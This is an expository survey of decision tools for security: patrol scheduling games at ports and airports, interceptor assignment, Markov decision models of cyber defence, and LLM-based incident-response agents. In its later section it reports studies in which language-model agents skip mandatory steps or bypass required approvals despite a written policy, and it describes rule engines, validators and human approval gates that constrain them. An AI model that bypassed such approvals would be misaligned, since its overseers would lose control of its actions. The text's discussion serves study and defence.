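PROTECT has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in Boston since April 2011 and later spread to New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Shieh, An and colleagues explain in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that contracted risk analysts valued each target by the economic damage, injuries and deaths that an attack could cause. Each patrol starts and ends at its base area and has a time limit, so a boat can visit many areas briefly or a few for longer. A longer visit is more likely to catch an attacker. PROTECT therefore measures coverage by how likely a patrol is to stop an attack, not just by whether a boat is present. Its solver, PASAQ, finds an approximate answer because the Coast Guard's model of the attacker makes the problem too hard to solve exactly.

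Shieh and colleagues describe no function for overriding PROTECT's schedules, but they gave crews some latitude. An early version sent boats to individual targets, which seemed like micromanagement, so they grouped nearby targets into areas. The Coast Guard can also pull a crew off patrol for other duties, which changes the coverage even if no one enters the change in the software.

Users sometimes mistook chance for a fault. One noticed that none of 60 test patrols started at 4 am or 4 pm and asked whether the program was broken. If every hour is equally likely, 60 patrols will miss about two of the 24 hours on average, so the gaps were expected. Filling them by hand would have made the schedule more predictable.

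### Evidence that the schedules work

The schedules did well in their developers' own models. Using payoffs from Los Angeles airport, Jain and colleagues found that three dog teams scheduled by the solver gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, compared with −1.47 for six teams placed with equal odds. If the payoffs are right, placing teams with equal odds wastes more than half of them. But the comparison doesn't test the payoffs, because the researchers used the same ones to build the schedule and to score it.

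A tougher simulation gave the attacker up to 100 days to look for patterns in where a single checkpoint was placed among five roads. On average, ARMOR's method did better than cycling through the roads or choosing at random without repeating a road on consecutive days, because the attacker could partly predict both of those methods. Taylor and colleagues also describe experiments in which paid volunteers tried to take gold guarded by pirates, in a game modelled on the airport's terminals. ARMOR's schedules did better than giving every target equal odds of being guarded in every condition, from players who could see nothing of the defence to those who could see all of it. These experiments are more informative than the simulations because real people chose the targets, although volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

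The field data are harder to interpret. Police at the airport's checkpoints found four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year, more than nine times the earlier monthly rate. But a larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and extra checkpoints would find more drugs wherever the police put them. Drivers carrying drugs also differ from the attacker in the model, who studies the checkpoints before choosing a road.

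A controlled trial would have been difficult. Jain and colleagues considered alternating the old and new methods over six months to a year, but everything else that affects security would have had to stay the same. An attacker watching during the trial might also have reacted to the mixture of the two schedules. Pita and colleagues also object on ethical grounds, because an experiment could leave the public with less than the best available protection.

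In Boston, the Coast Guard compared its patrol records from before and after PROTECT. Patrols had been scarce on one day of the week and plentiful on another, and crews had not consistently favoured the most valuable areas. Both problems disappeared without extra boats or crews. This is good evidence that the software changed the patrols, but there is much less evidence that it deterred attackers. A Coast Guard team that played the part of attackers judged that deterrence had improved, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures for this. Crews also received better guidance from that team, so the software may not be the only cause of the improvement.

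A long period without attacks would add little evidence that a patrol schedule deters them. At a site that would otherwise suffer one attack every 20 years on average, the chance of a decade without attacks is 61%. If a new schedule halves the rate of attacks, the chance rises to 78%, so a quiet decade is only about 1.3 times as likely if the schedule works as if it does nothing. If the schedule did nothing, the chance of a run without attacks would fall to 5% only after 60 years. Even then, attackers might have gone elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues count such displacement as a success for the airport, which makes sense for airport police but not for a national government.

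Much of the public evidence on air marshals comes from audits. In July 2009 the US Congress's audit office, GAO, described an independent 2006 review that found the service's approach reasonable but noted that some types of flight received less coverage than others. The review recommended choosing flights more randomly. In 2016 GAO found that the service based its deployments only partly on risk, and recommended giving risk more weight when dividing marshals between domestic and international flights. In a news report on the audit titled *GAO*, Adams (2016) says the split depended on factors such as travel budget and headcount. The Department of Homeland Security accepted all five of the audit's recommendations.

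An inspector general found that the TSA, which runs the air marshal service, had no baseline goals for measuring the effectiveness of the marshals' day-to-day operations (Government Executive, 2024). The service's budget for the 2023 fiscal year was $735 million, according to GAO.

These audits assess the whole programme, so they do not show how much IRIS contributed. They do point to a limit on any such software. If managers divide marshals between domestic and international flights by budget, even perfectly chosen odds of covering each international flight cannot correct a poor split. Marshals' schedules also have to change at short notice. HSToday's *Federal Air Marshals Suffer from Scheduling Unpredictability, Sleep Deprivation* reports that in 2018 the service expanded its coverage of certain high-risk missions that it typically learns about 72 hours ahead.

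Poachers strike often and leave evidence, so wildlife rangers can test their patrols better than defenders of airports and ports, who have traditionally had too few attacks to learn from. An and Tambe distinguish infrastructure games, in which a single attack ends the game, from "green" security games, in which poachers or illegal loggers act repeatedly and the defender replans after each round of reports. Researchers developing PAWS, a wildlife protection system, have used poaching data to model how poachers behave, giving anti-poaching patrols a closed loop.

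Snares, the wire traps that poachers set for animals, are especially useful for testing a risk model because rangers can count them. If rangers find 30 snares over 300 km in areas the model rated high risk, and five over 250 km in areas it rated low risk, the rates are 10 and 2 per 100 km. Such a test might take a season instead of 60 years. Rangers have to compare rates because walking further turns up more snares, much as police record more crime where they patrol more heavily. A falling rate is still ambiguous, because poachers may have moved or learned to hide their snares better.

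### When the assumptions fail

All these systems rely on experts to estimate the payoffs. A former air marshal writing in HSToday, a homeland security publication, quotes GAO's 2016 finding that the air marshal service's risk ratings drew on the "intuitive, qualitative perceptions" of 30 experts. Some errors in such ratings do no harm. In the three-target example, the best schedule is the same whether the third target is worth 2 or 3.5, because the attacker can expect to gain 3.75 elsewhere. But if the third target is really worth 8, the attacker will go there and gain 8, whereas a schedule based on the true value would have limited the gain to 5.1.

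Taylor and colleagues tested ARMOR by multiplying all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule did not change with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. This is a fairly mild test because it doesn't change the ratios between losses at different targets. Errors about which targets matter most are more dangerous.

Robust models deal with this by planning for a range of values. If the third target could be worth anything from 2 to 5, the defender can plan for 5 and cover the targets 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. The attacker's best average gain is then 4.29, whatever the third target is worth within that range. Under the original schedule, the attacker can gain 3.75 if the target is worth 2, as first estimated, but 5 if it is worth 5. The robust schedule therefore gives the attacker 0.54 more if the first estimate was right and 0.71 less if the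 target is worth 5.

ARMOR accounts for uncertainty about who is attacking by modeling different types of attacker. In tests with two types, Pita and colleagues found that the best schedule hardly changed as the probability of one type went from 10% to 90%. That is reassuring for an airport that cannot estimate those probabilities well, provided its list of types includes the real attacker.

The standard model also assumes that the attacker calculates perfectly. PROTECT replaces this with a "quantal response" model, in which attackers usually choose better targets but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that the attacker chooses target *t* is

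*q*ₜ = exp(*λA*ₜ) / ∑ exp(*λA*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all the targets and *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. If *λ* is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, the choice approaches perfect calculation. In the three-target example, an attacker with a *λ* of 0.5 chooses the unguarded third target 17% of the time.

After talking to Coast Guard experts, Shieh and colleagues chose a range of 0.5 to 4 and used 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, the resulting schedule did better over the range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. When they added random errors to the coverage crews delivered, it did better at every value they tested, from 0 to 6. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker tends to make several targets equally weak, so an attacker can exploit a shortfall at any of them.

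The choice of *λ* relies on expert judgement, because there were no attacks on the port from which to estimate it. Planning for a careless attacker can also let a careful one gain more. In the three-target example, the best schedule against a *λ* of 0.5 covers the first target about 66% of the time and the second about 34%. This cuts the average loss only from 3.45 to 3.42, while a careful attacker could gain 3.96 instead of 3.75.

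In this example, it matters less if the attacker observes the patrols poorly, because the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. Under the best schedule, the attacker can gain no more than 3.75 on average, whatever they believe, so publishing the odds would do no harm. An attacker who can see where the patrol is on the day is much more dangerous. That attacker gains 6 when the patrol is at the first target and 10 when it is at the second, or 7.5 on average. The defender would do better to keep the patrol at the first target permanently and lose 6. Randomising helps only if the attacker has to commit before seeing where the patrol is, which is a strong assumption for a marked police car or a checkpoint on a public road.

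Simultaneous attacks also change the best patrol probabilities. If two attackers strike different targets at once, the schedule designed for one attack results in a total loss of 7.5. Covering the first target 80% of the time and the second 20% reduces this to 6.8. Shieh and colleagues left both real-time surveillance and coordinated attacks to future work. A commander facing two attacks at once must also decide which to answer first, and cannot build that decision into a patrol schedule.

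## Assigning responders while an attack is under way

When several attacks are under way, a commander must divide the available responders among them, sometimes within seconds. Unlike a patrol planner, the commander already knows which targets the attackers chose. The theory of this problem is especially well developed in air defence.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s under the name of weapon-target assignment. Let *v*ᵢ be the damage that threat *i* would do if it got through, *p*ᵢⱼ the chance that one interceptor of type *j* stops it, and *x*ᵢⱼ the number of that type fired at it. With *N*ⱼ interceptors of each type, the defender chooses whole numbers *x*ᵢⱼ to

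minimise ∑ᵢ *v*ᵢ ∏ⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

subject to ∑ᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *N*ⱼ for every type *j*

The product is the chance that every interceptor fired at a threat misses, so the sum is the damage the defender should expect.

Suppose two threats would do damage worth 10 and 6, and a battery has three interceptors, each 70% effective. Firing one interceptor at each threat leaves an expected loss of 3 + 1.8, or 4.8. Firing the third at the larger threat cuts that threat's chance of getting through from 30% to 9% and the total expected loss to 2.7, compared with 3.54 if it were fired at the smaller threat.

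| Reduction in expected loss from | Threat worth 10 | Threat worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First interceptor | 7 | 4.2 |
| Second interceptor | 2.1 | 1.26 |
| Third interceptor | 0.63 | 0.38 |

A greedy rule gives each interceptor in turn to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. Here it takes the three largest numbers in the table: 7, 4.2 and 2.1. When all the interceptors are alike, the greedy rule always finds the best assignment, because each extra interceptor at the same threat reduces the expected loss by less than the one before.

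The figures assume that misses are independent. If the radar track is wrong one time in ten, and every interceptor then misses, an interceptor that hits 70% of the time overall must hit about 78% of the time when the track is right. Firing two would leave a 14% chance of the threat getting through, instead of the 9% calculated for independent misses. Ignoring shared causes of failure therefore overstates the benefit of a second shot.

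When the threats are alike too, it is best to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves this for a single salvo and compares it with random assignment, which is roughly what would happen if several batteries each picked a threat without coordinating. With ten threats and 21 interceptors that are 80% effective, 3.7% of threats get through under the even spread and 17.4% under random assignment. With 20 threats and 18 interceptors that are 90% effective, the figures are 19% and 44%. The gap shrinks when interceptors are plentiful or unreliable, so batteries with good interceptors gain most from a shared list of which battery is firing at which threat.

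### Why mixed weapons make the problem hard

The greedy rule can fail badly when interceptors differ. Suppose two threats would cause losses of 10 and 6 if not intercepted. A battery has one long-range interceptor that is 80% effective against either threat, and one short-range interceptor that is 70% effective against the larger threat but cannot reach the smaller one. The greedy rule sends the long-range interceptor to the larger threat, because that reduces the expected loss the most, by 8. The short-range interceptor can then only back it up, and nothing stops the smaller threat, so the expected loss is 6.6. Sending the long-range interceptor to the smaller threat and the short-range one to the larger threat cuts the expected loss to 4.2.

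Checking every assignment would avoid such mistakes, but 20 different interceptors can be assigned to ten threats in 10²⁰ ways, even if the crew must fire them all. No known method solves every large case quickly. Planners therefore use approximations, or exact methods that rule out most assignments without checking each one.

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, reformulates the problem so that standard software can solve it. The hard part is the product of miss probabilities, which Norkin turns into a sum by taking logarithms. Each threat's chance of getting through then falls along a smooth curve as the defender commits more firepower. Norkin approximates this curve with straight line segments, as closely as the user likes. An ordinary laptop solved his example, with 14 targets and 65 weapons of three types, in about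 0.19 seconds.

The solution spreads the weapons very unevenly, with all 30 of the weakest going to two targets. Three other targets kept a 64% to 80% chance of escaping, because only the scarcest type of weapon had a real chance of hitting them, and it would hit only one time in five. Fast computation cannot make up for the lack of a suitable weapon. A single example is also weak evidence of how solving time grows with the size of the problem, although Norkin cites a 2025 paper by Bertsimas and Paskov on solving very large cases in seconds.

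*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes a method for several agents that must divide targets among themselves while exchanging few messages. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a large language model assigns interceptors to targets while both are moving. The best target for an interceptor depends on the path it can fly, so a system would ideally choose targets and paths together, but practical systems often choose them separately. A language model does not guarantee a good assignment, so a developer would need to compare its choices with exact solutions on cases small enough to solve.

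### Firing, looking and holding back

A crew with enough time can do better by firing one interceptor at each threat and seeing which shots hit before deciding where to send the last one. In the original example with three identical interceptors, this reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8. Both first shots hit 49% of the time, which leaves the crew with an unused interceptor.

Norkin notes that even against a single threat, firing weapons one at a time until one hits gives the same chance of success as firing them all at once, but uses fewer on average. For example, two interceptors that each have a 70% chance of hitting will stop a threat 91% of the time either way, but firing the second only after the first misses uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two.

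Looking before firing again helps only if the crew can tell a hit from a miss. If one miss in five looks like a hit, the crew will sometimes hold back a second shot that it needs, and the threat's chance of getting through rises from 9% to about 13%. The crew also needs enough time to look and fire again, so against a fast missile it may have to fire both shots at once.

Even when the crew has to decide immediately, it may do better to keep the spare interceptor for a later threat. Firing it at the larger threat now gains 2.1. Suppose a later threat worth *V* arrives with probability *q* and would otherwise meet no defence. The saved interceptor is then worth 0.7*qV* on average, so the crew should hold it back if

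0.7*qV* > 2.1, or *qV* > 3

The threshold of 3 is the damage still expected from the larger threat after one interceptor has been fired at it. A 20% chance of a later threat worth 20 justifies keeping an interceptor in reserve, because 0.2 × 20 is 4, but a 10% chance does not, because 0.1 × 20 is only 2. A dispatcher with one free police car faces a milder version of the same choice, since the reserve has to last only until another car finishes its call.

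Norkin's model can include a penalty for every weapon fired. In this example, the penalty should equal the value of what the interceptor could achieve later, which may have little to do with its purchase price. Saving a $1 million interceptor is worth almost nothing to a battery about to be overrun, but saving the last interceptor guarding a power station before a likely attack may be worth far more than $1 million.

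### Decisions in sequence

Holding back an interceptor is a simple example of a decision that changes which choices are available later. The standard model for such decisions is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the reward or penalty for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the defender can ignore the history. A solution is a policy that gives the best action for every state.

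Hild and colleagues' German prototype for guarding closed sites such as airports uses a version of this model in which events occur at random times. The model divides the site into sectors, each with one of five threat levels, and a threat to one sector can raise the danger in others. The policy determines where to send guards or point cameras.

A site with four sectors has 625 possible combinations of threat levels, few enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly, but a site with ten has nearly 9.8 million. For larger sites, the prototype solves the problem separately for small groups of sectors, then acts on the group with the highest urgency score. Hild and colleagues tested this shortcut on a four-sector site, where they could also compute the best policy. With one guard, the shortcut performed 5.49% worse than the best policy on average when it treated sectors individually.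 The gap fell to 0.34% with sectors in pairs and 0.16% with sectors in threes. With two guards, the gap was 2% for pairs and 1.28% for threes.

The large improvement from pairs suggests that a planner has to account for links between neighbouring sectors but can ignore most of the rest of the site. The test used the same invented site both to choose responses and to score them, so it measures only how much worse the responses are when the planner takes the shortcut. Hild and colleagues planned to test whether the tool improved the choices of a company's security staff.

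The screen shows each sector's threat level, its value in millions of euros and its links to other sectors, so that a person can disagree with the recommendation for good reasons. It leaves out uncertainty, on the grounds that the model has already accounted for it. A guard who sees a red sector therefore cannot tell whether the rating comes from three cameras or one faulty sensor, and would need to know that before overruling it.

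### When the defender cannot see the intruder

On a computer network, the defender often does not know the current state. A partially observed Markov decision process covers this case by adding a set of observations, such as alerts, and the probability of each observation in each state. The defender keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and updates it with Bayes' theorem after each observation. The lowest expected cost from a belief *b* is

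*V*(*b*) = minₐ [ *C*(*b*, *a*) + ∑ *P*(*z* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′) ]

where *C* is the immediate expected cost of action *a*, the sum covers every possible observation *z*, and *b*′ is the belief after seeing *z*. An action can therefore be worth taking purely for what the defender will learn from it.

Suppose a defender thinks an intruder may be on a server. Restoring the server from a clean copy costs $40,000 and removes any intruder. Leaving a real intruder in place eventually costs $200,000. The defender can also wait an hour for a sensor that raises an alarm 80% of the time if there is an intruder and 10% if there is not. If the server stays online during that hour, an intruder does an extra $30,000 of damage. Containing the server by isolating it prevents this damage but costs $6,000 in lost work. After the hour, the defender must either restore the server or leave it alone. The table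 gives the expected cost of each option in thousands of dollars.

| Belief that an intruder is present | Leave alone | Observe for an hour | Contain for an hour | Restore now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | **13.8** | 16.8 | 40 |
| 30% | 60 | 33.4 | **30.4** | 40 |
| 50% | 100 | 53 | 44 | **40** |

The best choice is to observe if the belief is between about 4% and 20%, contain between 20% and 44%, and restore above that. A defender who starts at 10% should watch the server. An alarm raises the belief to 47%, which justifies restoring, while silence lowers it to 2.4%. A defender who starts at 30% should isolate the server first. If the sensor then stays silent, the belief falls to 8.7%. That is still too high to declare the server clean, so with another hour available, the defender should reconnect it and keep watching.

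Realistic versions quickly become complicated. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020), by two researchers at the US research organisation MITRE, describes a network of just four machines. To reach either of two important machines, an attacker must first take over the machine in front of it. The defender gains 10 points for every turn in which both important machines are safe and loses 800 if the attacker takes one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting a single machine in front, or 50 for resetting everything. A single reset loses fewer points when the sensors show where the attacker is, but the full reset is safer when they do not.

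In one version, each sensor gave a false alarm 10% of the time and the attacker did nothing on 90% of turns. The best policy included a long chain of situations in which repeated false alarms might be hiding a real takeover. Policies for some other versions had more than 100,000 decision points. Booker and Musman conclude that a person in a hurry probably couldn't make such choices.

That is good evidence that people cannot work out the exact best policy, but a simple rule might still perform almost as well. Booker and Musman expect short, simple strategies to work well on real networks, where attacks tend to have many possible routes but few steps. In their demonstrations, they do not compare the planner's performance with that of simple rules or human analysts.

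Methods that compute a whole policy in advance can also handle only small problems, even when their answers are approximate. Booker and Musman put the practical limit of the best ones at about 10,000 states. A network of 14 machines exceeds that limit if each machine can be either safe or compromised, since it has 16,384 possible states. Their planner instead samples possible futures during the attack and picks the action that does best across the sample. Similar methods have handled problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states in seconds, although their answers are also approximate and depend on a realistic simulation.

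The list of available actions can matter more than the quality of the planning. In another demonstration, an attacker stole a user's password and used it to reach a file server. At first the planner could only restore the server, which left the attacker able to return with the same password. After Booker and Musman added the option of disabling the account, the planner chose that instead and stopped the attack completely. Software agents that contain attacks on real networks also depend on such a list.

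The attacker in these models follows a fixed strategy, which is built into the probabilities of moving between states. This lets the planner exploit weaknesses in that strategy, but an attacker who notices can change it. Booker and Musman point out that a designer can assume a worst-case attacker instead. The resulting policy is more cautious and performs worse against less capable attackers.

### What the objective leaves out

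All these methods optimise a quantity the designer chose, and reasonable choices can lead to opposite decisions. Saghaian, La Porta and colleagues, in *Mission-oriented Security Model, Incorporating Security Risk, Cost and Payout*, consider computer services that compete for a few secure servers. Their model maximises the value of the services minus running costs and expected attack damage, and lets the operator stop a service.

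The option to shut a service down can change which service gets protection. Suppose service A earns 100 a day with expected attack damage of 30, and service B earns 20 with expected damage of 50. A secure server, where attacks do no harm, has room for only one of them, and running costs are negligible. If both services must keep running, the operator should put B on the secure server, for a total of 90 instead of 70. If the operator may shut B down, it should do so and put A on the secure server, for a total of 100. The people who depend on B then lose the service, and the calculation counts their loss only if the designer included it in B's value.

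Air defence raises the same problem of fairness between places. Suppose one threat would do damage worth 10 to a city, another would do damage worth 2 to a village, and the battery has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping its target. Firing both at the city's threat gives an expected loss of 2.9, while firing one at each gives 3.6. The standard objective, minimising expected loss, therefore leaves the village undefended. If the values come from property prices, a poor district can lose its protection because its houses are cheap.

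Norkin proposes preventing this by capping the chance that any one threat gets through. A cap of 30% guarantees the village one interceptor, but it increases the expected loss by 0.7 and raises the city's risk of being hit from 9% to 30%. A cap of 10% would require four interceptors, so the problem has no solution with two. The model can calculate how much each guarantee adds to the expected loss, but how much extra risk the city's residents should accept for the village's sake is a political decision. A government has to make it before an attack, since the crew will have no time to debate it.

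When the relative values are hard to estimate, Norkin also suggests maximising the chance of stopping every threat. This means sending one interceptor to each place, because the defence can't stop every threat if it leaves the village undefended. But this goal also involves a judgement about values, since it treats a hit on an empty warehouse as being as bad as a hit on a hospital.

Threat values can also be wrong. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes decision support systems that assign each aircraft a threat value for each place it might attack, then use those values to propose engagements. In the first example in this section, with threats worth 10 and 6 and three interceptors, many errors would be harmless. Assigning two interceptors to the first threat and one to the second is best as long as the second threat's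 true value is between 0.9 and 10. If its true value is 25, that assignment leaves an expected loss of 8.4, compared with 5.25 for the best assignment.

Better modelling can fix some of this. Norkin's model can include several possible attacks, weighted by probability, instead of relying on one guess. A planner can also test which errors about threats would change the assignment, and point the sensors at those threats first. But averaging over scenarios does not help if a missile is wrongly labelled a decoy in all of them.

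An attacker can also exploit the objective by sending cheap threats to use up scarce interceptors. Suppose a battery has 40 interceptors and receives ten more a month, and the attacker sends two cheap drones a day. If the crew fires one interceptor at each drone, it will run out in 24 days, even though every shot may have been worthwhile judged by that day's damage alone.

The same thing can happen within a single attack. For example, a battery might have eight interceptors, each 70% effective, as eight drones approach. Each drone would do 1 unit of damage, and there is a 25% chance that a missile will follow that would do 40.

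| Interceptors held back | Expected loss if no missile comes | Expected loss if it comes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 15.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | **4.7** |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

A model that includes only the drones would fire all eight interceptors. With the missile included, it would hold back two interceptors and let two drones through unopposed. Even a 3% chance of the missile would justify holding back one interceptor.

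But the attacker chooses whether to send the missile, so the 25% is only a guess about an opponent who may be trying to mislead the defender. A commander who prepares for the worst case should hold back four interceptors. An attacker who owns one missile and never fires it can then get half the drones past the battery unopposed. Treating the attack as a game, as the patrol planners did, can help the commander find a reserve that is harder to exploit.

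A better reserve rule still leaves the battery short of interceptors. Cheaper interceptors, larger stocks or stronger roofs would help, but governments have to pay for them long before the crew needs them. Until they do, holding interceptors in reserve means letting some drones hit homes or businesses that the battery could have defended. A government has to decide which places can be left at risk and whether to tell the people who live there.

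## Automated response in computer networks

Suspending an account uses nothing up, unlike firing an interceptor, and an administrator can usually reverse it within minutes. This makes automation attractive on computer networks, where software can respond to thousands of alerts a day, although it can repeat a mistake just as easily.

### One account from alert to closure

If an account logs in from Leeds at 09:02 and from São Paulo at 09:31, security teams call the resulting alert an "impossible traveler" alert, because nobody can travel that far in 29 minutes. One security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees, interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), already uses a language model to triage such alerts.

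Most of these alerts have an innocent cause, such as a phone that sends its traffic through a relay in another country. Suppose only 2% of them are real at this firm. The response software gathers more evidence and finds that the São Paulo login came from a device new to the firm, and that someone added a rule at 09:33 to forward invoices to an outside address. Based on past cases, the unknown device multiplies the odds of a theft by 10 and the forwarding rule by 20. If the two signs are independent, the probability of a theft rises from 2% to about 80%.

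The software can choose from three playbooks. The first requires a new password at the next login, which would leave the attacker in the mailbox until then. The second suspends the account, and the third wipes the manager's laptop. A probability of 80% is far above the action threshold for a suspension, but it does not justify wiping the laptop, which may have nothing to do with the theft and may hold useful evidence. The software suspends the account at 09:35.

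The console now shows the account as disabled, but at 09:38 the mail log records someone in São Paulo downloading 200 messages. The suspension blocked new logins but did not end a session that was already open. The software ends all the account's sessions, checks again five minutes later and finds no further activity.

Restoring the account takes longer. The attacker may be reading the manager's email, so the help desk confirms the manager's identity by calling a number on file. Staff set a new password, delete the forwarding rule and remove a second phone that the attacker had registered to receive login codes. If they reopened the account before removing that phone, the attacker could get back in. The manager is working again by 11:10, and the team closes the case after watching the account for two days.

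The team then considers suspending accounts automatically whenever an unknown device and a new forwarding rule appear together. Automatic suspension would have been triggered 12 times over the previous 90 days, and nine of those cases were real. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%, but even 43% is enough to justify a suspension of an hour or two. A longer test would need older records. Alibaba Cloud's response console keeps records for only 90 days by default, so a team that uses it has to save its own copies.

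### What playbooks do and what agents add

A fixed playbook gives the same response to the same inputs, and a team can read and test every branch before using it. But it covers only what its author foresaw. If the attacker had also authorised an outside app to read the manager's mail, for example, that permission could survive a password change. A playbook with no step for checking apps could then finish without errors while the attacker kept reading the mail.

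SentinelOne, a security company that sells an alternative to playbooks, describes them as fixed decision trees that fail when events don't go as expected, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*. In practice, analysts often adapt playbooks as they go, according to *PocketAgents* (2026), a paper on the design of defensive agents.

An agent built on a language model chooses each step based on what it has found so far. It might find the unfamiliar app in the log, check whether other employees had authorised it, and propose removing it everywhere. Staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described using language models for paperwork, to draft incident reports and summarise news of current threats. A bad summary can mislead a reader, but it cannot by itself cut anyone off from the network.

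An agent given a written policy may not follow it. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector security centre, and compared them with analysts' plans for the same incidents. A plan could consist entirely of permitted actions and still skip a mandatory step, put steps in the wrong order or bypass a required approval. Adding the same policy text to the instructions moved the two providers' results in opposite directions. The overall rates were stable across three reruns, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A team that switches providers therefore needs to retest its instructions, and it needs a separate program to check each plan.

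*PocketAgents* applies that check just before an action runs. Each agent investigates and submits a report in a fixed format, and a data file lists the actions its reports may request. Ordinary software with fixed rules then decides whether the requested action may run. An agent that misreads the evidence cannot introduce a new kind of action, but it can still request a permitted one against the wrong account.

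### A rule engine with a language model as adviser

A system for school and university networks gives its language model even less power. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule engine that sets each alert's severity and picks the playbook before the model receives any input. The system handles four kinds of alert: attempts to overwhelm a service, password guessing, attempts to exploit a software flaw, and suspicious scans.

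| Severity | What the system does | What the administrator does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Contains the threat at once, if the current policy and safety checks allow it | Can read the model's analysis afterwards |
| Medium | Prepares advice and waits | Approves or rejects the response |
| Low | Puts the source on a watchlist, where repeated activity can raise its severity | Nothing, unless the case escalates |

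The model receives the alert and a matching entry from a hand-maintained knowledge file, and writes an explanation with suggestions for the administrator. A validator replaces any field that the evidence does not support. If the model fails or takes too long, the system uses the knowledge entry alone, so the response never depends on the model.

The system checks an address against a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before blocking it, in case an administrator has added it to the list in between. Such a list matters on a campus, where many people may share one address. If 3,000 students reach the internet through the same gateway, blocking it because of one infected laptop cuts off all of them.

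The system records the administrator's decision separately from the result of carrying it out. Suppose an administrator approves seven blocks and rejects three, and the firewall then fails to apply two of the seven. A log that recorded only whether each address was blocked would show five blocked and five not blocked, without distinguishing the failures from the rejections. The two failures need repair because the threat is still active, while the three rejections may mean that a rule is too strict. A team that used this log to tune its detector might also treat the two failures as harmless cases.

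Interruptions create a similar problem. If the system crashes while applying a block, the block may already be in place when it restarts, and repeating the playbook could create duplicate rules. The system therefore checks the firewall for the expected rule. If the rule is there, it marks the case complete, and if it can't tell, it holds the case for a person. Similarly, Alibaba Cloud disables the retry button for some tasks because they are irreversible.

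The system passed all 96 functional tests, which covered the rules, the protected list, approvals, firewall changes, the model's safeguards and the queue of waiting alerts. Without the model or the firewall, the queue processed 100 events in 14 seconds. With the model handling one request at a time, eight alerts took 307 seconds, and one request waited nearly two minutes. At that rate, one computer could handle about 2,250 alerts a day. The Illinois supercomputing centre described earlier, which had 13,764 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, would need about six computers.

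The most informative test compared the rules and knowledge file alone with the same system plus the model. The output met all the automatic checks in all 30 runs without the model but in only 18 of 30 with it, even though the validator intervened in every run that used the model. Adding the model also made the analysis about 38 seconds longer. The comparison favoured the rules because the ten invented cases, each run three times, all matched existing entries, and because the model was very small. Huynh and colleagues sensibly recommend using rules by default and a model when an alert needs more interpretation, but they have not yet tested the system on unfamiliar alerts.

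These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that the rules are good, because Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts and set the severity limits for the experiment. They also did not run a long trial with administrators, so nobody knows how often the system would block legitimate users at a real school.

### What is deployed and who has measured it

Companies already sell agents that investigate and contain attacks, but most of the published figures on them come from the companies themselves. SentinelOne claims that its Purple AI carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and examines nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand. These figures don't show how many verdicts were right or how many investigations led to an automated response. According to Help Net Security, customers decide where the software may act alone and where it must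 wait for a person. The workflow features that connect investigations to responses were not due for general release until later in the quarter.

Blackpoint, another security company, claims that its agent contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in less than two minutes on average, and in as little as 21 seconds. The announcement, in Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*, does not specify the point from which this time is measured or how many legitimate users the agent has locked out. The agent also acts only on threats it identifies with high confidence, so the average excludes harder cases. If the agent contained 60% of attacks in two minutes each and people took an hour to contain each of the others, the average across all attacks would be about 25 minutes.

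Independent researchers mostly test agents on simulated networks or saved copies of compromised machines. In CAGE-2, a 2022 competition, programs defend a simulated network against a programmed attacker. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that a defender built purely on a language model matched the strongest entry that had learned by trial and error, and did so without retraining. That would be useful on real networks, which change constantly, but a simulated result is weak evidence of how the defender would perform against live attackers.

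*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a small model that simulates how an incident might develop under different responses before choosing one. The method treats the incident as a partially observed decision process, like the intruder example in the previous section, but doesn't need an expert to model the network first. Its recovery times were 23% shorter than those of larger, leading models. According to the paper, the evaluation needs more realistic time estimates, and the method may be slow on complex networks.

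*SecRespond* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test of 23 leading models. Each model received copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud machines, along with a security product's alerts and scan results, and had to find every intrusion and weakness and write a repair plan. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to search the disks for intrusions that had raised no alert. No model achieved complete detection and repair on any of the machines. Companies have released stronger models since the paper appeared in July 2026, so the scores may be out of date.

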